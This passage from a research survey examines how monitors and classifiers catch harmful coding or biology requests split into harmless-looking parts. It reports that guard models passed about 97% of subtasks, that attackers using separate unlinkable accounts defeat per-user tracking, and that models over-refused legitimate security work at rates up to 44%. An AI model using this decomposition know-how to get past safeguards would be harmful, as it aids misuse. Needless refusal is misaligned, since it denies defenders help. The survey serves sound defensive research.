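| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on examples of the same attack | 0.76 | 0.89 |

As released, the classifier gave the harmless part the higher score in about 40% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did better on jailbreaks, plausibly because a jailbreak still has to contain the harmful question in some form, whereas a part of a split question may leave out whatever made the original harmful.

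Training the classifier improved detection considerably, but the test conditions favoured the defender. The classifier trained on a fifth of the prompts, and one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had written all the attacks. A provider doesn't usually have a sample of the next attacker's requests. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, reached only 0.71 on individual requests.

A low AUC can mean that a classifier misses clues in the text or that the text contains none. The rise from 0.60 to 0.76 shows that the parts contained some clues the released version missed.

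### Does this carry over to code?

The main results concern multiple-choice biology questions, so the figure of 0.60 is not an estimate for code. Even a fragment of a biology question usually names an organism or a technique. A request for an upload function may contain no such clue, which would make it harder to classify. But code often comes with file names, comments and other project material, which could make requests easier to classify.

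A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on which harmless requests it is tested against. Brown and colleagues compared parts of harmful questions with parts of different, less harmful ones. Against matched benign requests for code, the AUC could be as low as 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Legitimate programmers also split their requests more often than people with legitimate biology questions do, so a narrow request is weaker evidence of misuse in code than in biology. Splitting a question made the final answers less accurate when a strong model was willing to answer it directly, so a biology student has little reason to split one. The gap between the table's two columns is the finding most likely to carry over to code, because in any subject one part of a task can leave out information about the task's purpose.

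*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides evidence from a setting closer to software development. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents in a simulated workplace with a code repository, a database and shared file storage. The tasks come from 101 handwritten templates in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. A model split each task into three to nine subtasks, averaging six.

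The researchers gave three guard models (classifiers that screen text for other models) each subtask without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. They also had people judge a sample of 150 subtasks.

| Guard model | Subtasks judged harmless | Agreement with people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 97.3% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 97.0% | 97.3% |

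The guard models' recall was only about 3% when every subtask of a harmful task was counted as harmful. But people who read the same subtasks mostly agreed with the models, so judging each subtask more accurately would not have raised recall much.

The 97% figure can't be used to estimate how often real attackers' requests look harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues designed the subtasks to be harmless in isolation and used the guard models to check that they were. Real attackers may be less careful. The benchmark also has no harmless tasks for comparison, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate or an AUC.

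A task with six parts gives a filter six chances to notice something. If a guard model flags 3% of subtasks and its flags are independent, it flags at least one part of a six-part task with probability

$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.17$$

That would be about one task in six, although a per-request filter would then block only the part it flagged.

The agents' own refusals followed a similar pattern. All seven agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested refused tasks much less often when given them in parts than when given them whole. Kumar and Maple (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute found in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* that models' refusals of direct requests did not carry over to a longer coding workflow.

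### Scoring the request and the answer separately

A single label such as "harmful" can hide whether the problem was the user's request or the model's answer. Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, scores the two separately. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that graders judge the request before they see the answer, so that a dangerous answer doesn't make the request look malicious or a harmless one make it look innocent.

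The graders then assess how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm. Scale AI also calls this uplift, but measures it by what the user would still have to do instead of by a difference in success rates. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. If a model supplies a working vulnerability scanner, Scale AI rates this as a medium finding when the user asked to check their own code and a critical finding when the user named a target. A model can also fail by refusing a legitimate request.

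In September 2026 Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. Another model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model (one that anyone can download) did worst, giving such answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

These results don't cover split tasks, because each prompt was a complete exchange with one message from the user. Under Scale AI's rule for split tasks, graders treat a model as having supplied a working tool if three partial answers in a conversation add up to one. Graders need the whole conversation to apply the rule, so it would not help with requests in separate sessions. The percentages also describe the models' answers, not how well a classifier would have sorted the requests.

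### Refusals of legitimate security work

To measure how often a model wrongly refuses, a test must include requests from people with a legitimate purpose. A model that refuses every security question would do well on a test made up only of harmful prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive.

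The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. It was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. Refusals were most common in some of the work that defenders most need help with:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---:|
| System hardening (removing weaknesses from a system's setup) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

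Models also refused requests more often when they contained security terms such as "exploit" or "payload" (30.5%, compared with 11.2% of other requests). Campbell and colleagues sorted existing requests by keyword, so part of this gap may come from differences between the tasks. A classifier that predicted refusals from numerical representations of each request's meaning reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for one that used only the security terms and claims of authorisation. Refusals therefore seem to have depended more on a request's general resemblance to harmful ones than on particular words.

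Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or said the user was a defender, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statements from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements caused many of the refusals. Models refused 50% of requests with both a security term and a claim of authorisation, but the other published rates imply that this group contained only about ten requests.

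The study is also limited by its 2024 models and its broad definition of a refusal, which included vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional. Because the competition prompts contained no harmful requests, the results don't show whether the more cautious models caught more misuse.

A model can reasonably distrust a claim of authorisation that it can't check, since an attacker can make the same claim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the content of a request instead. Its criteria are how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the task is, how much defenders would benefit, and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. The last criterion takes matched benign requests into account. A model can use it to justify answering a common request,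 but not to identify the rare user who will misuse the answer.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company strengthened a cybersecurity classifier in June after outside researchers found a weakness in it. The new version also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin. Blocked requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so users could still get an answer.

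Other blocks on legitimate requests follow from policy and would remain even if the classifier made no mistakes. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Professional security testers do much of the work in the high-risk dual-use category every day. Whether that work is legitimate depends on who does it and who authorised it, so Anthropic intends to block the whole category for Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it trusts.

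Providers can reduce false positives after a launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

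A classifier could produce a fall of that size by separating the two groups better or by flagging fewer requests overall. Anthropic attributes the improvement to finer distinctions and checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests. Its announcement gives no recall figures from before and after the change, so readers can't judge how much of the fall came from better separation and how much from less flagging.

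### One hundred harmful requests in a million

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The filter then makes

$$0.90 \times 100 = 90 \text{ correct flags} \qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999 \text{ false flags}$$

Of the 10,089 flagged requests, 90 are harmful, so precision is about 0.9%. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take a person about 840 hours. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one harmless request in 11,000.

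Split requests would make these results worse, because 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate is far better than the classifiers in Brown and colleagues' study could manage. An AUC doesn't determine recall at a particular threshold, but it gives a rough idea. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. Setting the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests exceed it gives these results:

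| Classifier and task | AUC | Harmful requests caught out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B as released, split questions | 0.60 | 2 or 3 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B as released, jailbreaks | 0.71 | 6 |
| Trained version, split questions | 0.76 | 9 |
| Trained version, jailbreaks | 0.89 | 28 |
| Filter in the example | 0.995 | 90 |

The provider would get 9,999 false flags in every row. Under this assumption, a classifier would need an AUC of about 0.995 to catch 90 of the 100 harmful requests.

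The provider could instead lower the threshold until the filter caught 90% of split requests. Brown and colleagues report that precision at that recall was 15.6% when one request in ten was harmful. Out of 1,000 requests, the classifier would therefore flag about 577, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 487 (54%) of the 900 harmless ones. Their result for one harmful request in a hundred implies that it would flag about 60% of harmless requests, or about 600,000 in the example with a million requests.

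A second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it checks the 10,089 flagged requests, also with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If its errors were independent of the first classifier's, 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones would remain, raising precision to about 45%. But two classifiers given the same text are likely to misclassify the same requests, so the provider needs other information, such as each person's other requests.

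### Adding the user's earlier requests

Brown and colleagues tested whether this information would help. Their monitor classified users rather than single requests, assuming that the provider could link all of a user's requests across sessions. Each simulated user had sent between 10 and 400 requests. Harmful users had sent a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, while harmless users had sent only harmless ones.

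The simplest stateful monitor reads only a user's latest requests, so it no longer includes an older harmful request once enough others have followed it. The researchers therefore designed a buffer that keeps up to 30 requests, however old, that the trained version of Llama Guard individually scored as most harmful. A model then reads the stored requests together and labels the user harmful or harmless.

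| Model that makes the final decision | AUC for one request | AUC for a user's history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model did worse than the small classifier on individual requests but gained much more from the history. Brown and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to learn from its context. The small classifier had trained on single requests, which may also have limited what it could learn from a group of requests.

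At 90% recall, the monitor's precision was still only 13% to 19%, so more than four in five of its flags were wrong. The paper reports these shares of wrong flags, 81% to 87%, as false positive rates, but they are false discovery rates (1 minus precision).

Brown and colleagues emphasise that the buffer's precision stayed in this range when harmful requests became rarer, while the single-request classifier's precision fell almost to zero. This comparison favours the buffer less than it seems to, because the buffer's precision is calculated over users and the classifier's over requests. The share of harmful users in the test needn't fall when each of them sends fewer harmful requests. In the most diluted case, only one in 4,000 of a harmful user's requests was harmful. If those histories also contained at most 400 requests, most harmful users had not yet sent a harmful one, so the monitor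 had nothing to detect. Its precision in that case probably reflects how many harmful users the researchers included.

The researchers found that diluting a harmful user's history with many harmless requests could still greatly increase false positives for every classifier they tested. The buffer works only if harmful requests tend to score higher individually than harmless ones. For code requests that look the same in harmful and harmless projects, the scores wouldn't help identify the harmful ones. If four of a user's 400 requests belonged to a harmful program and the buffer kept 30 at random, it would contain an average of 0.3 of the four, and the model making the final decision would usually receive none of them.

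## How much does it help to judge a whole session or a user's history?

Every monitor that remembers past requests needs a rule for what to keep, because long histories take a lot of compute to process and often contain private material. That rule determines which harmful tasks the monitor can recognise when they are split across requests, and which harmless users it flags by mistake.

### From one message to a whole session

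The rest of the session is the easiest evidence to add. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much it helps. They took 582 harmful tasks that other researchers had split into three to thirteen requests, added 583 harmless tasks, and had a model play out each task as a session with an agent. A monitor scored each session as it unfolded, with a threshold set to flag at most 10% of the harmless sessions.

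| What the monitor reads | AUC | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed sessions from about 22% to 4%. Even without the conversation, the monitor did much better than the classifiers that read single parts of split questions, plausibly because it saw the agent's actions and had a whole session in which to notice misuse. But one model wrote every session and simulated every tool. A 10% false positive rate is also far too high for live traffic, where misuse is rare.

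A monitor with high recall can also flag sessions at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the harmful goal. For the monitor that read the whole conversation, it did in only 17% of harmful sessions. Most of its other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. When the researchers showed the monitor the same conversation but had it rate only the agent's current action, the share rose to 43%. Much of the difference arose because the original monitor tended to flag the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it.

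A monitor's accuracy depends on both what it judges and how much of the session it reads. In a second set of sessions, the harmful instruction came from a tool's output, such as an email, instead of from the user. In these sessions, the monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, while the one that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985.

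Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment to intervene more narrowly. Their closure turn $t^*$ is the first turn at which delivering the model's answer would give the user enough to carry out the harmful goal:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{answers } 1 \text{ to } t \text{ together are enough}\}$$

Suppose a harmful program needs three parts, and a conversation supplies them at turns 2, 5 and 9. The closure turn is 9, because that is when the user gets the last part. Blocking turn 2 would also prevent the program, but it would block everyone who needs only the first part. To find the closure turn, a monitor has to check each answer before the user sees it, because the request alone doesn't show how much the answer will add.

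Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, pairing each harmful conversation with a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide at each turn whether to pass or block the answer. The table uses figures from Shen and colleagues' project page to compare the resulting monitor, TurnGate, with monitors that had no such training.

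| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Harmful ones missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at the closure turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with instructions only | 75.3% | 70.8% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 as a sequential monitor | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Training made more difference than size, since TurnGate missed fewer than half as many harmful conversations as GPT-5.2 and let more harmless ones through. It still blocked about one harmless conversation in six, a rate that Shen and colleagues describe as low. Those conversations were designed to be hard to tell from harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but developers who work on security have conversations much like the ones in the test.

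Reading answers in context need not require a lot of compute. The first exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built, which reads each answer alongside the conversation, used about 50% more compute than the separate input and output checks it replaced. Recruited testers found serious weaknesses in it at less than half the rate for the earlier checks, although this estimate rests on only two successful attacks.

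Their final system uses about 3.5% as much compute as the old checks. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide. In roughly 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness. Since the system doesn't guard against malicious code, these results don't show how well the same design would judge fragments of code. The system also checks only one conversation at a time, so it can't recognise a task split across sessions.

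### What can a monitor remember between sessions?

A monitor that covers several sessions could keep everything, but most designs keep only part of the history.

| What the monitor keeps | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | A growing text to read at every check | The model overlooks scattered evidence |
| Recent messages | Low and fixed | The early parts of a project drop out |
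| Most suspicious messages | Scoring every message and rereading the selection | Parts that look harmless never get in |
| Running summary | Very low for each message | Details fade before they become relevant |
| Capabilities already supplied | A model's reading of each session, and experts' time | Unlisted attacks go unnoticed, and unrelated harmless work adds up |

A full log contains the most information, but a model may not use it well. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, gave a model the complete record of requests from many sessions and asked it to find attacks. The model lost about half its recall when the attacks were rewritten so that they could be detected only by combining sessions. A judge that read one session at a time lost about as much. The full record fitted easily into the model's context, so the loss didn't come from missing text. Once a log outgrows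 the context, an operator normally cuts the oldest messages, which may include the first steps of a slow attack. A judge that sees only a window of recent messages can miss those steps even when the full log would fit.

In the same experiment, a buffer of the 50 highest-ranked fragments was the only kind of memory whose recall did not fall. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and models from one developer. Like any method that selects fragments because they look suspicious, this buffer can also miss parts of a task that look harmless.

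Keeping fragments in order of suspicion can also add computation. When a model processes a text again, the provider can reuse its earlier calculations up to the first place where the text has changed. If a new fragment enters a buffer of 50 at position 40, the model has to process only the last 11 positions again, but if it enters at position 1, the model has to process all 50. Azarafrooz therefore proposes basing 30% of a monitor's overall score on how stable the beginning of its buffer is.

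A **running summary** avoids rereading altogether. The simplest version is a single number. Cunningham and colleagues' probe keeps a moving average of its scores while the model writes an answer, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. *DeepContext* (2026) applies a richer version to whole conversations. A small neural network turns each message into a list of numbers, and a second network combines that list with a stored representation of the conversation so far. The system is designed to add less than 20 milliseconds per message.

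A monitor that summarises earlier messages has to discard details before it is clear which ones will matter. If it keeps 90% of its old state at each step, an early clue retains only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original weight after 20 further messages. A trained network can retain some clues for longer, but it has to identify them as relevant when they arrive, and a file-upload function gives little indication that it will matter later.

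### Magnet: a list of capabilities already supplied

The detector in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead records what the model has given each user, whether or not it looked suspicious at the time. Experts first list capabilities, such as code that sends email, and specify which ones each kind of attack requires. A model then reads the answers from one session and marks each capability 1 if the session supplied it and 0 if not. The detector does not use the user's requests, because a user can easily lie about their purpose.

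The result for session $j$ is a binary vector $v_j$. Magnet joins a user's vectors with a bitwise OR, which gives 1 in every position where at least one session has a 1:

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

Suppose an attack requires five capabilities and a user has had four sessions:

| Session | Vector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10000 |
| 2 | 01000 |
| 3 | 01000 |
| 4 | 00010 |
| All sessions joined | 11010 |

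No session supplied more than one capability, but together they supplied three of the five. The third session changed nothing because it repeated the second. Magnet flags a user who has received at least a set fraction $\theta$ of the capabilities required for any attack on the list. If $R$ is the set of capabilities an attack requires, the condition is

$$\frac{\text{number of capabilities in } R \text{ that } V \text{ contains}}{\text{number of capabilities in } R} \ge \theta$$

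Here the fraction is 60%, so the user would be flagged at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. A reviewer would also see the three capabilities that led to the flag, which are easier to check than a single suspicion score.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other compressed a user's history to the 20 messages most similar to the descriptions of attacks, a buffer modelled on Azarafrooz's. All three used the same language model to make their judgements. The comparison uses F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number and is low if either of them is low:

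$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its F1 and recall. All of these percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. With that split, the per-session detector would have caught 75 attacks, the compressed history 121 and Magnet 126. Most of the gain therefore came from looking across sessions. The two kinds of memory differ by only five attacks, which could easily be chance.

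The even split also makes precision look better than it would be in practice. Magnet's figures imply that it flagged 6 of the 168 harmless scenarios, or about 3.6%. If 100 out of 100,000 users were harmful, the same rates would produce 75 correct flags and about 3,570 false ones, for a precision of 2%.

Developers might receive more false flags than that, because Isak and Dressman drew their harmless cases from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and from failed simulated attacks, not from people building software. The bookkeeper's invoice program contains code that sends email, so it would count towards an attack that requires such code. Because Magnet leaves out users' requests, attackers can't use them to mislead it with false explanations, but it also can't consider the bookkeeper's true explanation.

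The evidence for Magnet's robustness is mixed. In their introduction, Isak and Dressman say that harmless sessions dilute the signal in a compressed history, but in their test, adding such sessions had little effect on any of the detectors. Repetition had a larger effect. With 25 copies of one session's messages, recall on a sample of 100 attacks fell from 59% to 43% for the compressed history and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. In principle, copies can't change the result of a bitwise OR, so Magnet's smaller drop probably reflects variation in how the model marks capabilities.

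The study covers only two kinds of harm, phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon, and assumes that each attacker uses one account. Magnet also checks only for attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and experts wrote the breakdowns that the test attacks were based on. It would miss a new kind of attack until someone added it to the list, unless the attack shared enough capabilities with a listed one to be flagged.

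### Grouping similar requests as they arrive

A monitor can also organise its memory by content instead of by user. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one that works while requests are coming in. Unlike the buffer in the earlier Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses study, which Brown also led, this monitor doesn't need all of a user's requests under one label.

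For each request, an ordinary monitor first scores the current context for suspicion. A second model converts the context into a vector $e$, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares $e$ with the centres $c_1, \dots, c_M$ of the existing groups and picks the closest:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \, \langle e, c_j \rangle$$

If the request is too different from the closest group, it starts a new one. Otherwise it joins that group and shifts its centre slightly. Each group keeps its most suspicious contexts. When a request looks suspicious enough, or a group has gathered enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the stored contexts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

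Comparing a request with the group centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The language model reads several contexts together only in rare cases, so about 99% of requests took almost no longer than with the ordinary monitor.

The researchers hid simulated attacks on hard cybersecurity exercises among harmless coding and web sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

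| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With groups | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With groups | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped at both levels of traffic. At the higher level, catching 85% of attacks meant refusing something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor would have had to do so in 9% to catch as many. With 27,200 harmless conversations, one of the traffic sizes Brown and colleagues mention, 4.3% is about 1,170 conversations. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

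Six testers with full access to the monitor spent two months trying to defeat it. They showed that ambiguous examples could stay in a group in its memory for too long and cause false flags on later requests, so the researchers began removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious contexts. In these tests, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then levelled off.

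The test's rules were stricter than a provider's would normally be. They forbade exploit exercises from security competitions, although students and professionals practise on them. Brown and colleagues don't argue that providers should refuse these exercises, and they warn in their language model's instructions that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. The harmless traffic came from general software and web tasks, so the false positive rates don't show how often the monitor would interrupt a security team.

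### When the monitor can read the assembled repository

A coding agent often works inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history of changes. If the provider's monitor can read the repository, it can identify which functions exist, which ones call each other, and how names, comments and configuration files describe the project. It then doesn't have to reconstruct the program from scattered requests.

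Joining requests by repository instead of by user could prevent some of Magnet's false flags. Suppose a freelance developer has three clients, and each client's project supplies one capability on the list: 10000, 01000 and 00010. Joining them by user gives 11010, or three of the five capabilities, even though no single repository has more than one. The monitor could also check whether the parts work together, for example whether the function that reads files passes them to the one that uploads them.

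There is little direct evidence on how well judging a whole session or a user's history works. The closest evidence concerns a different threat, in which someone slips a weakness into a project that other people will use. Isak and Dressman summarise *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), in which coding agents often introduced such weaknesses over a series of ordinary-looking tickets, and AI reviewers approved about a quarter of the resulting changes. In that setting, the defender owns the finished code and can have it reviewed as a whole, whereas someone collecting parts for a harmful program can assemble them where the provider can't see.

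Reading more of the history may not be enough by itself. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which agents spread a hidden side task across several code changes. Only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs could catch it.

A project may also be too large for a monitor to read at once. At ten tokens per line, the Zig version of Bun would be more than five million tokens, while many current models accept about one million. A monitor would have to read such a project in pieces, or read only each change with a summary of the rest, and either method brings back the problem of deciding what to leave out.

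Even a complete repository can't always show whether a program is meant for backup or theft, since the architects' program and the thief's may have identical code and keep the storage address in settings outside the repository.

### Privacy and developers who build many tools

Longer histories make mistakes more likely for busy users, because a bitwise OR never removes a capability. Suppose an attack requires five capabilities, and each session of a harmless developer has a 1% chance of supplying any one of them, independently of the others. After $n$ sessions, the chance that the developer has received a particular capability is

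$$p = 1 - 0.99^n$$

After 10 sessions, $p$ is about 10%, and the chance of at least three of the five is 0.75%. After 100 sessions, $p$ is 63% and that chance is 74%, although the developer's work is no more suspicious than before. A provider could raise the threshold for heavy users, join vectors by project or let old entries expire, but each change would also let through some harmful projects, especially slow ones.

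Some histories would also include flags for help the user never received. Pramod and colleagues tested sessions in which the agent refused as soon as the user asked for the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions. A provider looking for signs of intent may find such flags useful if someone keeps trying, but they don't show that the user obtained anything. Magnet would record nothing for an answer that was only a refusal.

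Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and one that keeps a longer history is more intrusive. Conversations with a coding model can include details of unreleased products, passwords pasted by accident and data about a company's customers, who never agreed to the provider's terms. If the monitor also reads repositories, it covers code written by the user's coworkers, who may not use the model at all.

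Some services may keep sessions separate. *The Violation State* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly triggered ChatGPT's copyright safeguards in 30 sessions. Each new conversation started with the same behaviour, without warnings or extra caution. Separating sessions protects people from lasting consequences after a false flag, but it also lets someone start afresh after a real violation. The experiment can't rule out slower reviews of accounts, and it tested copyright requests rather than requests for malicious code.

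The kinds of memory differ in how much they reveal. A full log exposes everything. A buffer of the most suspicious messages holds less text, but it keeps the passages most likely to embarrass a user or get her into trouble. A capability list is the smallest. With one bit for each of 200 capabilities, Magnet's record of a user would take up 25 bytes, and the provider could delete the conversations after updating the record. But a 1 in that record doesn't show whether the code was for a client's website or a stolen identity. If the provider has deleted the conversation, neither a reviewer nor the developer can use it to correct a false flag.

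## What if related requests cannot be linked to one user?

A capability list such as Magnet's works only if the provider knows which sessions belong together. Suppose the thief who wants the architects' drawings asks for each function from a different account, and the provider can't connect the accounts. Each account's list then contains only one capability and doesn't come close to the threshold. The provider could combine all its users' lists, but honest customers ask for the same functions, so the combined list would soon contain every capability.

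*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much protection is still possible when related requests cannot be linked to one user, and how many harmless requests a provider would have to block to achieve it.

### Two worlds with the same log

In their model, the provider has the text of every request so far and the account it came from. It can also link accounts as far as records such as timing and network routing allow. It doesn't know who combines the answers. One person may use several accounts with no visible connection, and an office may share one account among people who work on unrelated programs.

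Suppose three accounts each ask for one function, and the three functions together are enough for a crude program that steals files:

| Account | Request | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find files changed since yesterday | A photographer sorting new pictures | The thief |
| 2 | Compress a folder | A student handing in coursework | The thief |
| 3 | Upload a file to an address | A shop publishing its price list | The thief |

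The provider's log contains only the first two columns. Nobody receives more than one function in the first world, but the thief receives all three in the second.

A monitor bases each decision on the log so far and perhaps on random numbers. The first request is the same in both worlds, so with the same random numbers the monitor makes the same decision. The second request and the log before it are then also the same, and this holds for every later request. The monitor therefore blocks the same requests in both worlds, although blocking them prevents a theft in one world and is a mistake in the other.

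A better text classifier would still use the same text. Sun and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to anything else the provider calculates from the log, such as a summary, a suspicion score or the model's draft answer.

### The price of stopping an attack

The two worlds show that a monitor can't be certain. To find out how much this uncertainty matters, Sun and colleagues consider an ideal monitor that has unlimited computing power and the complete log, and knows exactly which function each request provides. The provider also has a fixed list of harmful tasks and the functions each one requires.

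Suppose a task requires three functions, and an attacker requests each one once. Harmless users make 30, 20 and 12 matched benign requests for these functions, respectively. The monitor can stop the task by withholding any one function, and withholding the third blocks the fewest benign requests. The attacker's request for that function is one of 13 that look equally likely to be harmful. If the monitor blocks it with probability 0.5, it must block the other 12 with the same probability on average, for an expected six wrongful blocks. To stop the task with certainty, it must block all 12 benign requests too.

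Let $c_{hi}$ be the number of matched benign requests for function $i$ of task $h$. The cost of stopping task $h$ is the smallest of these numbers, and $D$ is the total for all tasks:

$$d_h = \min_i c_{hi} \qquad D = \sum_h d_h$$

If the provider accepts an expected $B$ wrongful blocks of matched benign requests, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can guarantee for every task is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

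The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The attacker fixes all requests in advance and tries to get each function only once.
- The listed functions are the only way to complete a task.
- No request counts towards two functions or two tasks.
- Nothing the monitor can observe makes the attacker's request more or less likely to be harmful than the matched benign ones. Sun and colleagues call this role exchangeability.
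- The monitor knows the relative numbers of matched benign requests, or at least which function of each task is cheapest to withhold.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. If a monitor blocks the attacker's request for a function with probability $p$, it blocks $c_{hi}p$ harmless requests on average, and $d_h$ is the smallest $c_{hi}$ for task $h$. The numbers of harmless requests blocked for different tasks add up because the tasks share no requests. A monitor can reach the limit with a single random draw. With probability $B/D$ it blocks every request for the function with the smallest $c_{hi}$ in each task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

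Sun and colleagues apply the formula to 91 tasks with 11,393 matched benign requests, for which $D$ is 1,998. If the provider is willing to wrongly block 1% of these requests, $B$ is about 114 and the attack success rate is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%.

| Matched benign requests blocked | Lowest attack success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 94% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 17.54% | 0% |

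The share of benign requests that must be blocked to stop every task, 17.54%, depends mostly on how many functions each task requires. The 91 tasks require 365 functions, or about four each, and the monitor has to withhold one function per task. If every function had the same number of matched benign requests, the monitor would have to block 91/365 of them, or about 25%. The actual figure is lower because the monitor can choose the least requested function of each task. If the number of benign requests for every function doubled, the percentage would stay the same, but twice as many people would be blocked.

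The formula also measures success on the task that is hardest to prevent. A provider that cares about the average could start with the tasks it can stop by blocking the fewest benign requests. It could then prevent a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.23% of matched benign requests, about half of what the formula for the hardest task would require.

### Recognisable accounts

The least realistic assumption may be that the monitor can learn nothing from accounts. Suppose all harmless requests for a function come from one long-standing account, while the attacker's request comes from a new one. For one function of each task, the monitor can block the first request from any unknown account and allow later ones. This stops every attack but wrongly blocks the harmless account's first request in each task. With 91 tasks, that is 91 of 11,393 requests, or 0.80%, compared with 17.54% when every harmless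 project also comes from a new account.

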